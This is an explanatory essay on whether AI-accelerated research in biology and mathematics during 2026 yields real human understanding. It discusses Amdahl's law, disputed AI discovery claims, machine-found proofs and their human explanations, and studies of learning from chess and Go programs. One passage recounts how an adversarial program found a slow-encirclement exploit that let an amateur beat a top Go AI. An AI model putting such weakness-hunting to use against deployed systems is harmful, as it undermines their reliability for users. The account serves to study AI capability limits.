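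Amodei expected AI to speed up biology greatly. He estimated that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as genome sequencing. He thought these discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. As evidence, he noted that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and that they often come later than they could have. Biologists have known about CRISPR, a natural system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. However, much of that time went into experiments. For example, it was not until 2007 that researchers at a food company showed by experiment that bacteria use CRISPR to resist viruses. Amodei called his predictions guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI.

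A commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei gave no reason why AI should stay only slightly above the best humans for five or ten years. Another commenter pointed to a note in which Amodei said he expected AI to build better AI, but thought this would matter less than people imagine because each gain in intelligence would add less than the one before.

### The bottleneck formula

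Computer engineers have a formula for this effect, usually called Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, who put forward the idea behind it in 1967. Let p be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and suppose thinking becomes s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A ten-year project might involve six years of thinking and four years of experiments, so that p is 0.6. If machines think ten times as fast as people, the thinking takes 0.6 years and the project 4.6 years, which is about 2.2 times faster. At a hundred times human speed, the project takes 4.06 years. Unlimited speed saves about three weeks more, bringing the project down to four years and the speed-up to 1/0.4, or 2.5 times.

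The speedup depends heavily on p, the share of the work that is thinking. Mathematicians do few experiments, so p is close to 1 in their field. If it were 0.99, unlimited thinking speed would make the work a hundred times faster. This is one reason to expect the most dramatic machine results in mathematics and related subjects, such as the claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any computer needs to solve certain problems.

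The formula assumes that better thinking leaves the experiments unchanged, which is what Anissimov denied. Suppose the experiments take only a fraction r of their former time because the AI chooses them better. The speed-up becomes

1 / ((1 − p)r + p/s).

If p is still 0.6 and thinking takes no time, halving the experimental time doubles the speed-up from 2.5 to 5. If ten experiments could replace a thousand, r would be 0.01 and the speed-up would be 250, so the ten-year project would take about two weeks. Kelly and Anissimov could both accept this arithmetic, because they disagree about the value of r.

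Nobody has measured r for science as a whole, but one long experiment is enough to keep it high. If three of the project's four experimental years are a trial that must follow patients for three years, the project will take at least three years, so it can't go more than 3.3 times faster. Kelly's example of longer life is an extreme case, because it takes decades to show directly that a treatment adds ten years to people's lives. A blood test that reliably predicted lifespan would let researchers finish sooner, but they would first have to show that the test was reliable, probably with records that others spent decades collecting.

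### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Copies of Claude had searched a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists had given "only high-level direction". The search led to a system that Anthropic named ART, which occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a reverse transcriptase gene, a gene for a second protein and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Biologists first noticed CRISPR because of similar repeats. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the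 repeats and the second protein as parts of a larger system.

Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* and Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* give enough detail to divide the work into steps.

| Step | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Anthropic's scientists | An instruction to find interesting new reverse transcriptases |
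| Search the database | About 950 Claude agents in 21 hours | Over 200,000 enzymes, reduced to 3,500 candidates and then to 20 |
| Notice the pattern | One Claude agent | A report on the repeats, after the agent counted them, compared known systems and searched the literature |
| Test it in the laboratory | Human scientists | Early signs that cells copy the repeats into short RNAs |
| Find out what the system does | Nobody so far | Function unknown |

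Anthropic estimated that an expert would need weeks or months to do the search. If the expert needed a month of round-the-clock work, the agents were about 34 times faster. But if finding out what ART does takes five years, including a month for the search, an instant search would shorten the project by less than 2%. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work comes after someone finds an interesting pattern. Amodei would answer that AI will plan the later experiments too. Even then, people or robots will have to carry them out, and Yuval Elani of Imperial College London thinks robots are still far from managing the fiddly, one-off tasks of a biology laboratory.

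Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same system. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reports that the group identified it in 2022, called it "jumbotrons" and had not yet published. Mestre also denies that it resembles CRISPR. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two groups describe the same genes in the same viruses. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and he had given it access to drafts of his dissertation and shared project files. He suspects that his material may have reached the model but says he cannot show that it did.

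Mestre thinks it more likely that Anthropic's biologists knew more and steered the search more than the announcement suggests. According to Sabah, he told the Anadolu news agency that Claude had received a narrow problem and a dataset that experts had already processed. Two groups also commonly reach the same result independently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that a Stanford team had described a comparable but distinct system, and that other scientists had not yet reviewed Anthropic's results.

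If Claude found the repeats without help from Mestre's files, the case supports Anissimov's view that existing data contain discoveries people have overlooked. It would be a modest example, since at least one group had noticed this one. However Claude found the repeats, nobody yet understands them. Searching the same database further is unlikely to show what the system does for the virus. Biologists will have to remove or change its parts and see what happens.

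### Ideas and the number of researchers

Advocates of the singularity expect AI to hugely increase the number of researchers, a larger change than speeding up one project. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured what past increases had achieved. They treated a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the average researcher's contribution. If ten researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes a hundred to achieve the same 2%, research productivity has fallen tenfold. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker.

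"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell in almost every area it examined. The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Because growth is research effort multiplied by research productivity, it slowed to roughly half its earlier rate (23/41 is about 0.56).

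This decline is partly due to measuring progress in percentages. A researcher who adds the same amount to crop yields each year adds a smaller percentage each time. The economist Thomas Philippon has argued that productivity also grows by fairly constant amounts. But on either measure, a much larger research effort has not produced faster growth.

If research productivity halves every 13 years, the number of researchers must double every 13 years to keep growth steady. Human populations cannot do that for long. Machine researchers could, because anyone with enough computers can copy them, and doubling their number every year would easily outpace the decline. A single large increase would speed up growth only temporarily. In the American figures, research productivity fell by about 3% for each 1% rise in the economy's productivity. If that continued, a thousandfold increase in researchers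 would make growth a thousand times faster at first, but growth would return to its old rate once the economy's productivity had risen tenfold, because research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 10³, or 1,000. That tenfold rise would still equal about 155 years of growth at 1.5% a year.

Copied minds would probably achieve less than this. Bloom and colleagues counted all research spending, so each of their "researchers" includes a share of the laboratories, materials and technicians. A thousand times as many minds in the same laboratories would soon be waiting for equipment, and identical copies might also pursue the same ideas. But machines may avoid one cause of the decline. Human scientists must learn more than their predecessors did before they can contribute, while a machine can copy what another machine has learned. Copying will not help, though, if ideas are harder to find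 mainly because people found the easy ones first.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

More researchers and better instruments can supply missing data, but for some questions no achievable amount of data is enough. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could therefore calculate the whole future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, explains why even a mind with unlimited thinking power could not do this. Every measurement has some error, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. For weather, the standard example, Heninger and Johnson put the limit of useful forecasts at about ten days, after which a simulation does worse than a guess from past weather at the same place and time of year.

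If the error in a forecast doubles every d days, starts at size e and makes the forecast useless when it reaches size E, the forecast lasts d × log₂(E/e) days. Because of the logarithm, each extension of the same length requires reducing the starting error by the same factor again. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated from advanced weather models that tenfold better starting measurements would extend day-to-day weather forecasts by up to five days. A tenfold improvement allows about 3.3 more doublings, so the errors double roughly every day and a half. A thousandfold improvement allows about ten more doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and would add about 15 days, while adding another 15 would require measurements a million times better than today's.

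Better measurements extend forecasts less in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double much faster than errors in large weather systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that day-to-day weather can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead, however good the instruments. A superintelligence might design better satellites and decide where to point them, but it could not forecast far past that limit.

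A superintelligence could still predict a good deal about chaotic systems. We can predict that July in Paris will probably be warmer than January, even though we can't say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when single events are not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suspect that the human brain is partly like this, which would make people harder to predict and manipulate, but they treat the question as unsolved. It is also possible to get results without prediction, as when a family insulates its house without knowing next month's weather.

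Scientists can understand a system without being able to predict it. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes 150 metres after ten million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after a hundred million. Nobody can therefore predict where on its orbit the Earth will be then. Yet astronomers understand very well the laws that govern the planets' motion, and they use them both to send spacecraft past Jupiter and to explain why the long-range forecast fails.

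## Whether machine discoveries become human understanding

In 2026 AI systems gave mathematicians hundreds of results that were probably true but that nobody could explain. Such a result adds to human understanding only if someone checks that it is right and finds an explanation that other experts can follow. Those experts must also be able to use the idea on their own problems. A result can stall at any of these steps, and some of those from 2026 have gone much further than others.

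### The four-colour theorem and Thurston

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one. A computer checked for each arrangement that if a map containing it needs five colours, some smaller map does too. This contradicts the assumption that the map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. The computer ran for over a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

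According to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, confidence in the computer proof of the four-colour theorem grew and became almost universal after other mathematicians produced a simpler one, which still needed a computer. Neil Robertson and colleagues published that version in 1997, with 633 arrangements. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had written a formal proof, in which a computer can check every step. Anyone who follows the argument learns that hundreds of arrangements each pass a test, but finds no common reason why they do, and so still doesn't learn why four colours are enough.

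The American mathematician William Thurston discussed the case in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt about the theorem. Thurston held that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one part of the answer. He used the derivative in calculus to show what understanding involves. A person can think of it as the slope of a curve, the speed of a car at one instant, a rule for rewriting symbols, or what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. These descriptions agree, but someone who knows several can solve problems that someone who knows only one cannot.

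Thurston also described his work in the 1970s on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers. He quickly proved a series of important results, but his papers took for granted much that he had never explained. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because they thought he was finishing it, though he believed plenty of good problems remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into lectures and notes, and many people joined him.

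In Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, which *Nature* published in 2000, enhanced "metahumans" do all the original science and share it in a form that ordinary people cannot take in. Human scientists are left to interpret the metahumans' results and inventions.

### What a computer check establishes

Formal proof took Gonthier years of specialist work, but AI systems can now write long formal proofs themselves. Most of these systems use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier steps or basic axioms. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, so programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages. A bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

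Lean's kernel can check a proof only against the statement that somebody typed. Lean's basic counting numbers start at 0, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0, and Lean will certify that 3 − 5 = 0. A user who knows this convention won't be misled, but a statement in advanced mathematics can depend on dozens of definitions. A mistake in any of them may turn a famous problem into an easy one, and the kernel will still accept the proof.

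In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists what a careful check involves. Experts must agree that the formal statement expresses the problem, and the code must run without errors. Separate tools must then confirm that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers must accept the proof. A team can complete all these steps without anyone understanding the argument.

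### From Navier–Stokes to Yang–Mills

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to describe flowing liquids and gases. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which is called a "blowup". Real water can't move infinitely fast, so in a blowup the equations would no longer describe the fluid properly. As Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, OpenAI claimed that a fluid starting at rest can blow up when pushed by an outside force, which the official problem allows.

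OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours and published a 166-page paper with a Lean version. The mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) mostly accepted the result but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, a Fields Medalist, said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper didn't distinguish important parts from routine ones or explain how its ideas fitted together, but he thought serious rewriting could still make it useful. Mathematicians had hoped that a solution would give them new tools for studying complicated flows such as turbulence, but knowing only that a blowup exists doesn't provide those tools.

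A careful reader of the paper might not be studying the proof that the computer checked. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code doesn't match the written argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to invalidate the result, but it matters a good deal for understanding, because the computer's check covers the code, which is hard to read, and not the paper, which people would try to learn from.

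On the same day, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) surveyed them four days later. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems, about 234, and special cases of another 27%. It had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. They reported that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026), Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee gave OpenAI's own count as 300 formalised results. The two figures agree if the percentage refers to papers, since 42% of 722 is about 303.

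One of Lee's senior colleagues found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Kakeya conjecture concerns the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle in any number of dimensions, and mathematicians had previously proved it only up to three. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. It implies that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, gives the new method's running time as roughly exp(n/√(log n)). Because √(log n) grows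 without limit, the hypothesis is false if the method works. But √(log n) is only about 1.4 times as large for a million variables as for a thousand, so the saving grows very slowly.

OpenAI released the written output for both of those results. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Physicists already rely on the theory because its predictions match experiments, so they could gain from a proof mostly by reading it.

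### The Riemann proof, from 17 million lines to six pages

The October release included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis limits how far the true count can differ from this estimate. Leech and colleagues explain that OpenAI's model proved the error is at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce this limit to roughly x^(1/2). There are about 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. The October result allows an error of around 100 trillion in estimating that count, while the full hypothesis allows around 100 million.

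Six weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. He chose the approach, starting from a simpler setting he already understood, and wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), he admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

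Even so, the note gives some idea of how the proof works. Alpöge traces it to an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who solved a simpler counterpart of the problem using repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a tenfold zero as ten, so it can have tenfold zeros at no more than ten points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so Alpöge and Claude built a substitute from a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

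Other people began shortening and explaining the proof almost at once. The details in the table come from the Lean and Mathlib communities, Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Version | Length | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Lean code by Alpöge and Claude | 17 million lines | Certified the next day |
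| 22 November | Michael Rubinstein's account of the ideas, second draft | 265 pages | Incomplete |
| 25 November | Lean code by Luke Sernau and colleagues, written to be readable | About 300,000 lines | Proves the same results |
| 25 November | Compact Lean code by the same team | About 76,000 lines | Passed Rubinstein's checks |
| Late November | Two step-by-step accounts in ordinary mathematical language | 1,155 and 1,687 pages | Written with much help from AI and not yet fully reviewed |
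| 2 December | Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* | 6 pages | Sets out the central argument |

One reader would need almost 20 years for the first version and about 26 working days for the compact one, at the pace assumed earlier for an imaginary proof of 10 billion lines. This reduction took five days, whereas about two decades passed before anyone cut the list of arrangements for the four-colour theorem to 633. But a reader who followed every line of the compact code would still not necessarily learn why the hypothesis is true.

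Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, goes further by dividing the argument into 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, the only whole number between 0 and 999 that is divisible by 1,000 is 0. The proof gets its bounds from a much more elaborate conflict of this kind. Holtz, of the University of California, Berkeley, built on Rubinstein's account and Sernau's simplification. In under two weeks, experts could start to teach a proof that its own author had been unable to explain fully. However, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still reported on 2 December that Maynard thought no human fully understood it.

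Nobody yet knows how much new mathematics the proof contains. In March Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador compares how widely several proofs draw on different fields and likens Claude's approach to the deep search with which the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. He concludes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, though he says that he isn't a mathematician and that software generated his analysis. The proof could still contain the kind of new connection Tao described, because in Rubinstein's account it links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that surprised people. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved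 math's most famous problem* says it is too early to know whether the ideas will help elsewhere.

### Machine results that people have used

The clearest case of a person building on a machine's idea came in May. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows hardly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with about n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is around 10⁻³⁸. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that Will Sawin soon improved the construction to about n^1.014. With Sawin's exponent, a million times as many points give about 1.2 million times as many pairs, compared with almost exactly a million times as many under the model's exponent. Sawin could hardly have made such an improvement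 without understanding why the construction worked.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows how much effort it can take to understand a machine's discovery. The conjecture concerns lists of equations, each giving the difference between two unknowns, like clues saying that one clock is three hours ahead of another. It says that even if some set of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is as hard as a large class of famously difficult problems. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. When OpenAI released a proof in October, with a Lean version, she spent nearly all her time for several weeks trying to understand it. She worked with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and with Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, other colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

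On 4 November she gave a three-hour public lecture. She explained where earlier attempts had got stuck and how a new code construction, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test", gets past the obstacle. She also highlighted two smaller ideas that may be useful elsewhere, including a trick with harmonic numbers for bounding probabilities. Her husband, Aaronson, noted that the lecture did not cover the soundness analysis, the part of the proof that rules out false positives. Experts are still writing fuller accounts.

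The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, took less work to make understandable. A startup called Physical Superintelligence announced in early November that it had obtained the proof with an internal Claude model. By 8 November, four computer scientists at MIT and Stanford had written an exposition, and other experts had gone through the argument. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof, but he trusted it because it had a Lean certificate and those experts had followed it, which is how most scientists trust most results. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that for some papers by 20 human authors, each author understands only one part, and that this is fine.

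If each of the 372 October problems took five experts a month to digest, roughly what the Unique Games proof seems to have required, the total would be 155 years of one person's work. The world's mathematicians could manage that, but only a handful of people know any one problem well enough, and AI systems may produce the next few hundred results before those people finish.

When a result is reused, that doesn't always mean a person has understood it, because machines can also extend proofs. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the Riemann method to a wider family of functions. An independent check found that the code runs and relies on exactly three outside assumptions, but someone still has to confirm that these match the published theorems they represent.

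### What chess and Go players learned

Mathematicians have had only months to learn from these proofs, while chess and Go players have been learning from stronger machines for years. Chess and Go programs can also be hard to interpret. Stepan Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that nobody can look at the numbers inside a chess program's neural network and say what insight it uses to win.

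Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such insights from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers for lines of play it preferred with those for lines it rejected, and looked for patterns that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions. They also looked for patterns common in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.

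Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the chosen patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried new positions illustrating the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. This comes close to showing new understanding, because the players had to choose moves in unfamiliar positions without the machine.

The study had only four players, though. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. Every player received the teaching, so the researchers couldn't compare them with similar players who had only practised. The researchers also chose patterns that a weaker program could learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

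Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied Go on a much larger scale. They used a superhuman Go program to compare more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the program's own choices, simulating 58 billion game patterns to do so. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and these were better than earlier new moves had been.

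The records don't show whether the players understood why their moves were good. Players who memorised the openings a program plays most often would also score better, especially when a similar program does the scoring. In a separate study, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professionals improved most in the early part of the game, where memorising is easiest but good judgement is also especially hard.

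In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine studied a method found by a machine and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program, without computer help during play. Researchers had trained another program to look for the top program's weaknesses. The method it found was to surround its opponent's stones slowly, which the opponent often failed to detect. But a Go player finds out within hours whether an idea works, while a mathematician trying to apply a new idea may wait years.

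### Who will write the explanations

Many people expect the machines that find proofs to explain them too. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), by Mario Krenn and colleagues, describes three ways AI could contribute to scientific understanding. It could work like a microscope, giving scientists information that experiments cannot. It could suggest ideas that people then develop, as OpenAI's model did for Sawin. Or it could understand something itself and pass that understanding on to people, which Krenn and colleagues had not yet seen any AI do.

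Krenn and colleagues proposed a test for the last possibility. A human student learns a theory from a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, and a referee questions the student and teacher separately about new situations. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher has understood the theory and passed it on. Kristian Gonzalez Barman and colleagues (2024) later outlined a benchmark that would ask people and machines why things happen and what would happen if conditions changed. Of these experiments, Schut's chess study comes closest to Krenn's test, although it tested players' moves rather than their explanations.

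Machines already do part of the explaining. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write his account of the Riemann proof. The biologist Casey Dunn (2026) had a Claude model write *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, an interactive guide for readers who begin with nothing more than a sum. It explains clearly what the hypothesis means, which is much easier than explaining why it is true.

Stan Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that machines could search for equivalent proofs that people would find easier to follow. He thinks length is a good guide to how easy a proof is to follow, since using familiar concepts and naming repeated patterns make it shorter. But Sernau's team made the readable version of the Riemann proof about four times as long as the compact one. Removing repetition helps readers until the cuts start to remove explanations.

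In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who often uses AI, is less hopeful about the current models. He finds that they spend paragraphs on elementary details and hide the main point in a passing phrase. Gómez-Serrano had made a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes paper. This fault may be temporary, since models have improved quickly at other mathematical work. But even a perfect explanation takes time to learn, and Idrissi argues that people will do this work only if universities give them time and credit for it.

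Mathematicians earn credit mainly by proving theorems. Idrissi relays David Bessis's argument that a hard theorem used to be public evidence of other achievements, such as developing the language needed to state it. AI can now supply the theorem without those achievements. A mathematician quoted by the blog aggregator Planet Musings says he has solved so many problems with GPT Pro that he could release ten papers this semester, and that ordinary career measures would reward him for it. If people respond to those rewards, the number of unexplained results will grow faster.

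Some mathematicians already feel a loss, because they had hoped that the search for a Riemann proof would force someone to discover why the hypothesis is true. Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that AI had supplied the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. In August Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that 2026 was clearly the last year of mathematical research as people had known it. He now wonders when, "if ever", there will be time to digest all the solutions.

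Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge. He borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book, and said that Alpöge had found the one with the proof and taken it off the shelf. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote. Calegari also agreed with Jacob Tsimerman that anyone who does mathematics for understanding has much to look forward to. What happened with Unique Games in the six weeks after the October release supports him, since people who had been stuck for years could suddenly see what they had missed. Thurston's experience with foliations is the main reason to doubt that this will happen everywhere. His results were correct and important, and they came from a human who was willing to answer questions, but people left the field because they thought someone else was finishing it.

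### Illusions of understanding

People may also stop looking for an explanation because they wrongly believe they have one. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned that scientists who rely on AI could produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do because they have a machine's answer. They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. And they may think a tool has no standpoint, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

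Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) have since examined 41.3 million scientific papers. They found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5% narrower. The narrowing fits Messeri and Crockett's worry about exploration, though it is small, and the two groups of scientists may have differed in other ways. Counting topics also doesn't measure what anyone understood.

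Daniela Fernandes and colleagues tested whether people can judge their own work when AI helps them. In one experiment, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from a law school entrance test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. People who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. The participants weren't scientists working in their own field, who might judge their work more accurately.

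Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how well students who had practised mathematics with AI did once it was taken away. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version set up as a tutor, or with only their usual materials. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the students without AI, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had used only their usual materials, although they didn't think they had learned less. The tutor gave hints rather than answers, and its students did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

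## What earlier technologies did for understanding

About 2,400 years ago, Plato described a similar danger from writing. In his dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that people who learn to write will stop exercising their memories and will appear wise without being wise. Most later scholars believed instead that writing made people better thinkers, and many have made comparable claims about printing, the telescope and the microscope. These technologies are the best precedents for the claim that a singularity would bring new understanding. They have had centuries to take effect, so historians and psychologists can check who came to understand more, and how soon.

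### Writing in ancient Greece

The best-known claim for writing comes from *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), by the British anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt. They pointed out that people without writing must keep their traditions in memory and pass them on in conversation. Each generation drops or alters whatever no longer fits, usually without noticing. Around 1900, the people of Gonja, in what is now northern Ghana, said the founder of their state had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become ruler. Two of the divisions disappeared at about that time, and sixty years later people said he had five sons.

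Written records make such adjustments harder. British officials in Nigeria wrote down the long family trees that Tiv people cited in court. Forty years later the Tiv said the written versions were wrong, while the officials treated them as fact. Neither side realised that the Tiv had kept changing the family trees to match current relations between groups.

Goody and Watt believed that contradictions of this kind led the Greeks to criticise their own traditions. The Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet in the eighth century BC and wrote down Homer's poems between about 750 and 650. Over the next two centuries Xenophanes rejected Homer's badly behaved gods, and Hecataeus called many Greek stories ridiculous. By about 400 BC Thucydides had written a history based on his own notes and eyewitness reports. Goody and Watt also connected the alphabet with logic, because the idea of rules of argument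 that apply to every speaker seems to have appeared in the same period. By their dates, the whole change took more than three centuries.

Greece is only one case, though, and its trade was also reviving while contact with the East brought wealth and new techniques. Goody and Watt called their own generalisations "extremely tentative and hypothetical". Cole and Cole (2006) recount in *Rethinking the Goody Myth* that Kathleen Gough used evidence from China and India to dispute the idea that literacy turns people against myth and authority. Goody agreed that writing might be necessary for such changes but was not sufficient. Earlier Greek history supports this. Mycenaean Greeks had a script until about 1200 BC but used it mostly for palace accounts, and no philosophy or critical history is known to have resulted.

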